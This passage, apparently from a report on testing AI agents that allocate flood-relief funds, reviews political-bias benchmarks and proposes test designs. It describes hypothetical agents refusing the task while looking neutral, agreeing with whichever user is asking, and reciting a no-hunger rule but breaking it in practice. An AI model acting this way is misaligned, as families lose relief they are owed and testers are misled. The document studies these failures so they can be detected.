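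In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), no model cooperated at a rate within the human range in a repeated dilemma, where players choose in each round whether to cooperate. In another game, where players paid into a common fund, eight of eleven models started out contributing about as much as people did, but none was close by the final round. People tend to contribute less as such a game goes on, while seven of the models contributed more. A test of a flood agent should therefore run for as many rounds as there will be payments, because the agent's first decision may resemble a person's more than its later ones do.

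Deck and colleagues had groups of models vote, behind a veil of ignorance, on a principle for an imaginary society. Most groups chose a floor constraint, as most student groups had. The models were not then given a budget to spend under that principle, so the experiment did not test whether they would keep to it.

### Tests of political even-handedness

Developers test neutrality mainly by examining what their models write. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help with opposing positions, such as Democratic and Republican health care policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet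 points for the other would score badly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). The grader was a Claude model, which could have biased the scores toward its own family, but GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time.

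The scores have since risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 without any standing instructions from the company, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. Much of the gain came from requests for funny stories with a political point and to persuade the user.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes 100 topics and asks about each in five ways, from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. A version of GPT-5 then scored each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

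- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully
- refusing without good reason

The older models' worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and more on angry ones, especially angry liberal ones.

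These tests are useful for the op-ed case, but they would miss the hypothetical model with the lean of 0.8, because neither test checks how a model pays out money. That model could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax and still choose the more equal split nine times in ten when it has 4 million dollars to pay out and no rule to follow.

An average score can also hide bias on redistribution. If 3 of the 150 topics concerned redistribution, a model that was completely one-sided on all three would lose only about 2 points. Anthropic and OpenAI both focused on American politics, although OpenAI reports early signs that the kinds of bias are similar elsewhere. Anthropic graded only one reply to each short prompt, so its test cannot detect a model that gives way when a user keeps insisting.

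OpenAI also estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT replies shows any political bias. The rate is low partly because few people ask ChatGPT slanted political questions. An agent running a relief fund makes a distributive choice with every payment, so ChatGPT's low rate would not be reassuring about such an agent.

### How the failures show

A model can recite the rule and not apply it. For example, it may say in conversation that nobody should go without food, but when it is given the fund, a list of households and forty other instructions, it may divide the money according to losses and leave 12 families with nothing. Such a model would score perfectly on questions but often break the rule on tasks, so the tester has to give it both. The closest published example here is the gap between what GPT-4o picked from a menu and what it produced unaided, though that gap concerns equality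 rather than a minimum. The tasks should include the hungry families among ordinary paperwork, because announcing an ethical dilemma in the prompt would reveal what to look for.

To detect whether a model simply agrees with the user, the tester has to vary the user's views. The tester runs each task twice, once with a user who says that taxes are theft and once with a user who says that fortunes are theft, and subtracts the model's political lean in one run from its lean in the other. A large difference shows that the model agrees with whoever is asking, even if its average lean is zero. The tester should compare breach rates in the same way, because a model should not let a family go without food because the user is a libertarian. OpenAI's finding that models tend to amplify the slant of angry questions suggests that testers should include angry users as well as polite ones.

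An agent's use of one country's poverty line everywhere is harder to notice, because every plan looks reasonable to a tester from that country. The American line for a single person is about 16,000 dollars a year. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is 3 dollars a day, or about 1,100 dollars a year, adjusted for price differences between countries. An agent that used the American figure in a poor country would find nearly everyone below the minimum and leave the city no money to allocate. If it used the World Bank's figure in Ohio, it would decide that a family sleeping in a car had enough. To check for this error, the tester can move the same flood from Ohio to Bangladesh and compare the goods that each household ends up with. The amounts of money should differ greatly, but the days of food and liters of clean water should be nearly the same in both places.

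A model that refuses a task can look neutral because its answers favor nobody. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 as a grader sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but had not done what the user asked. In the flooded city, an agent that refused in this way would write only that sharing out relief money raises difficult questions on which people disagree. Its lean would be zero. Its breach rate would be close to 100 percent if the tester counted inaction as a breach, and zero if the tester counted only harmful payments.

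The tester also has to distinguish refusing from asking, since the two can look alike in a log of payments. A reply should count as asking only if it goes to someone with the authority to decide, states what each formula would pay, and arrives after the agent has sent the food.
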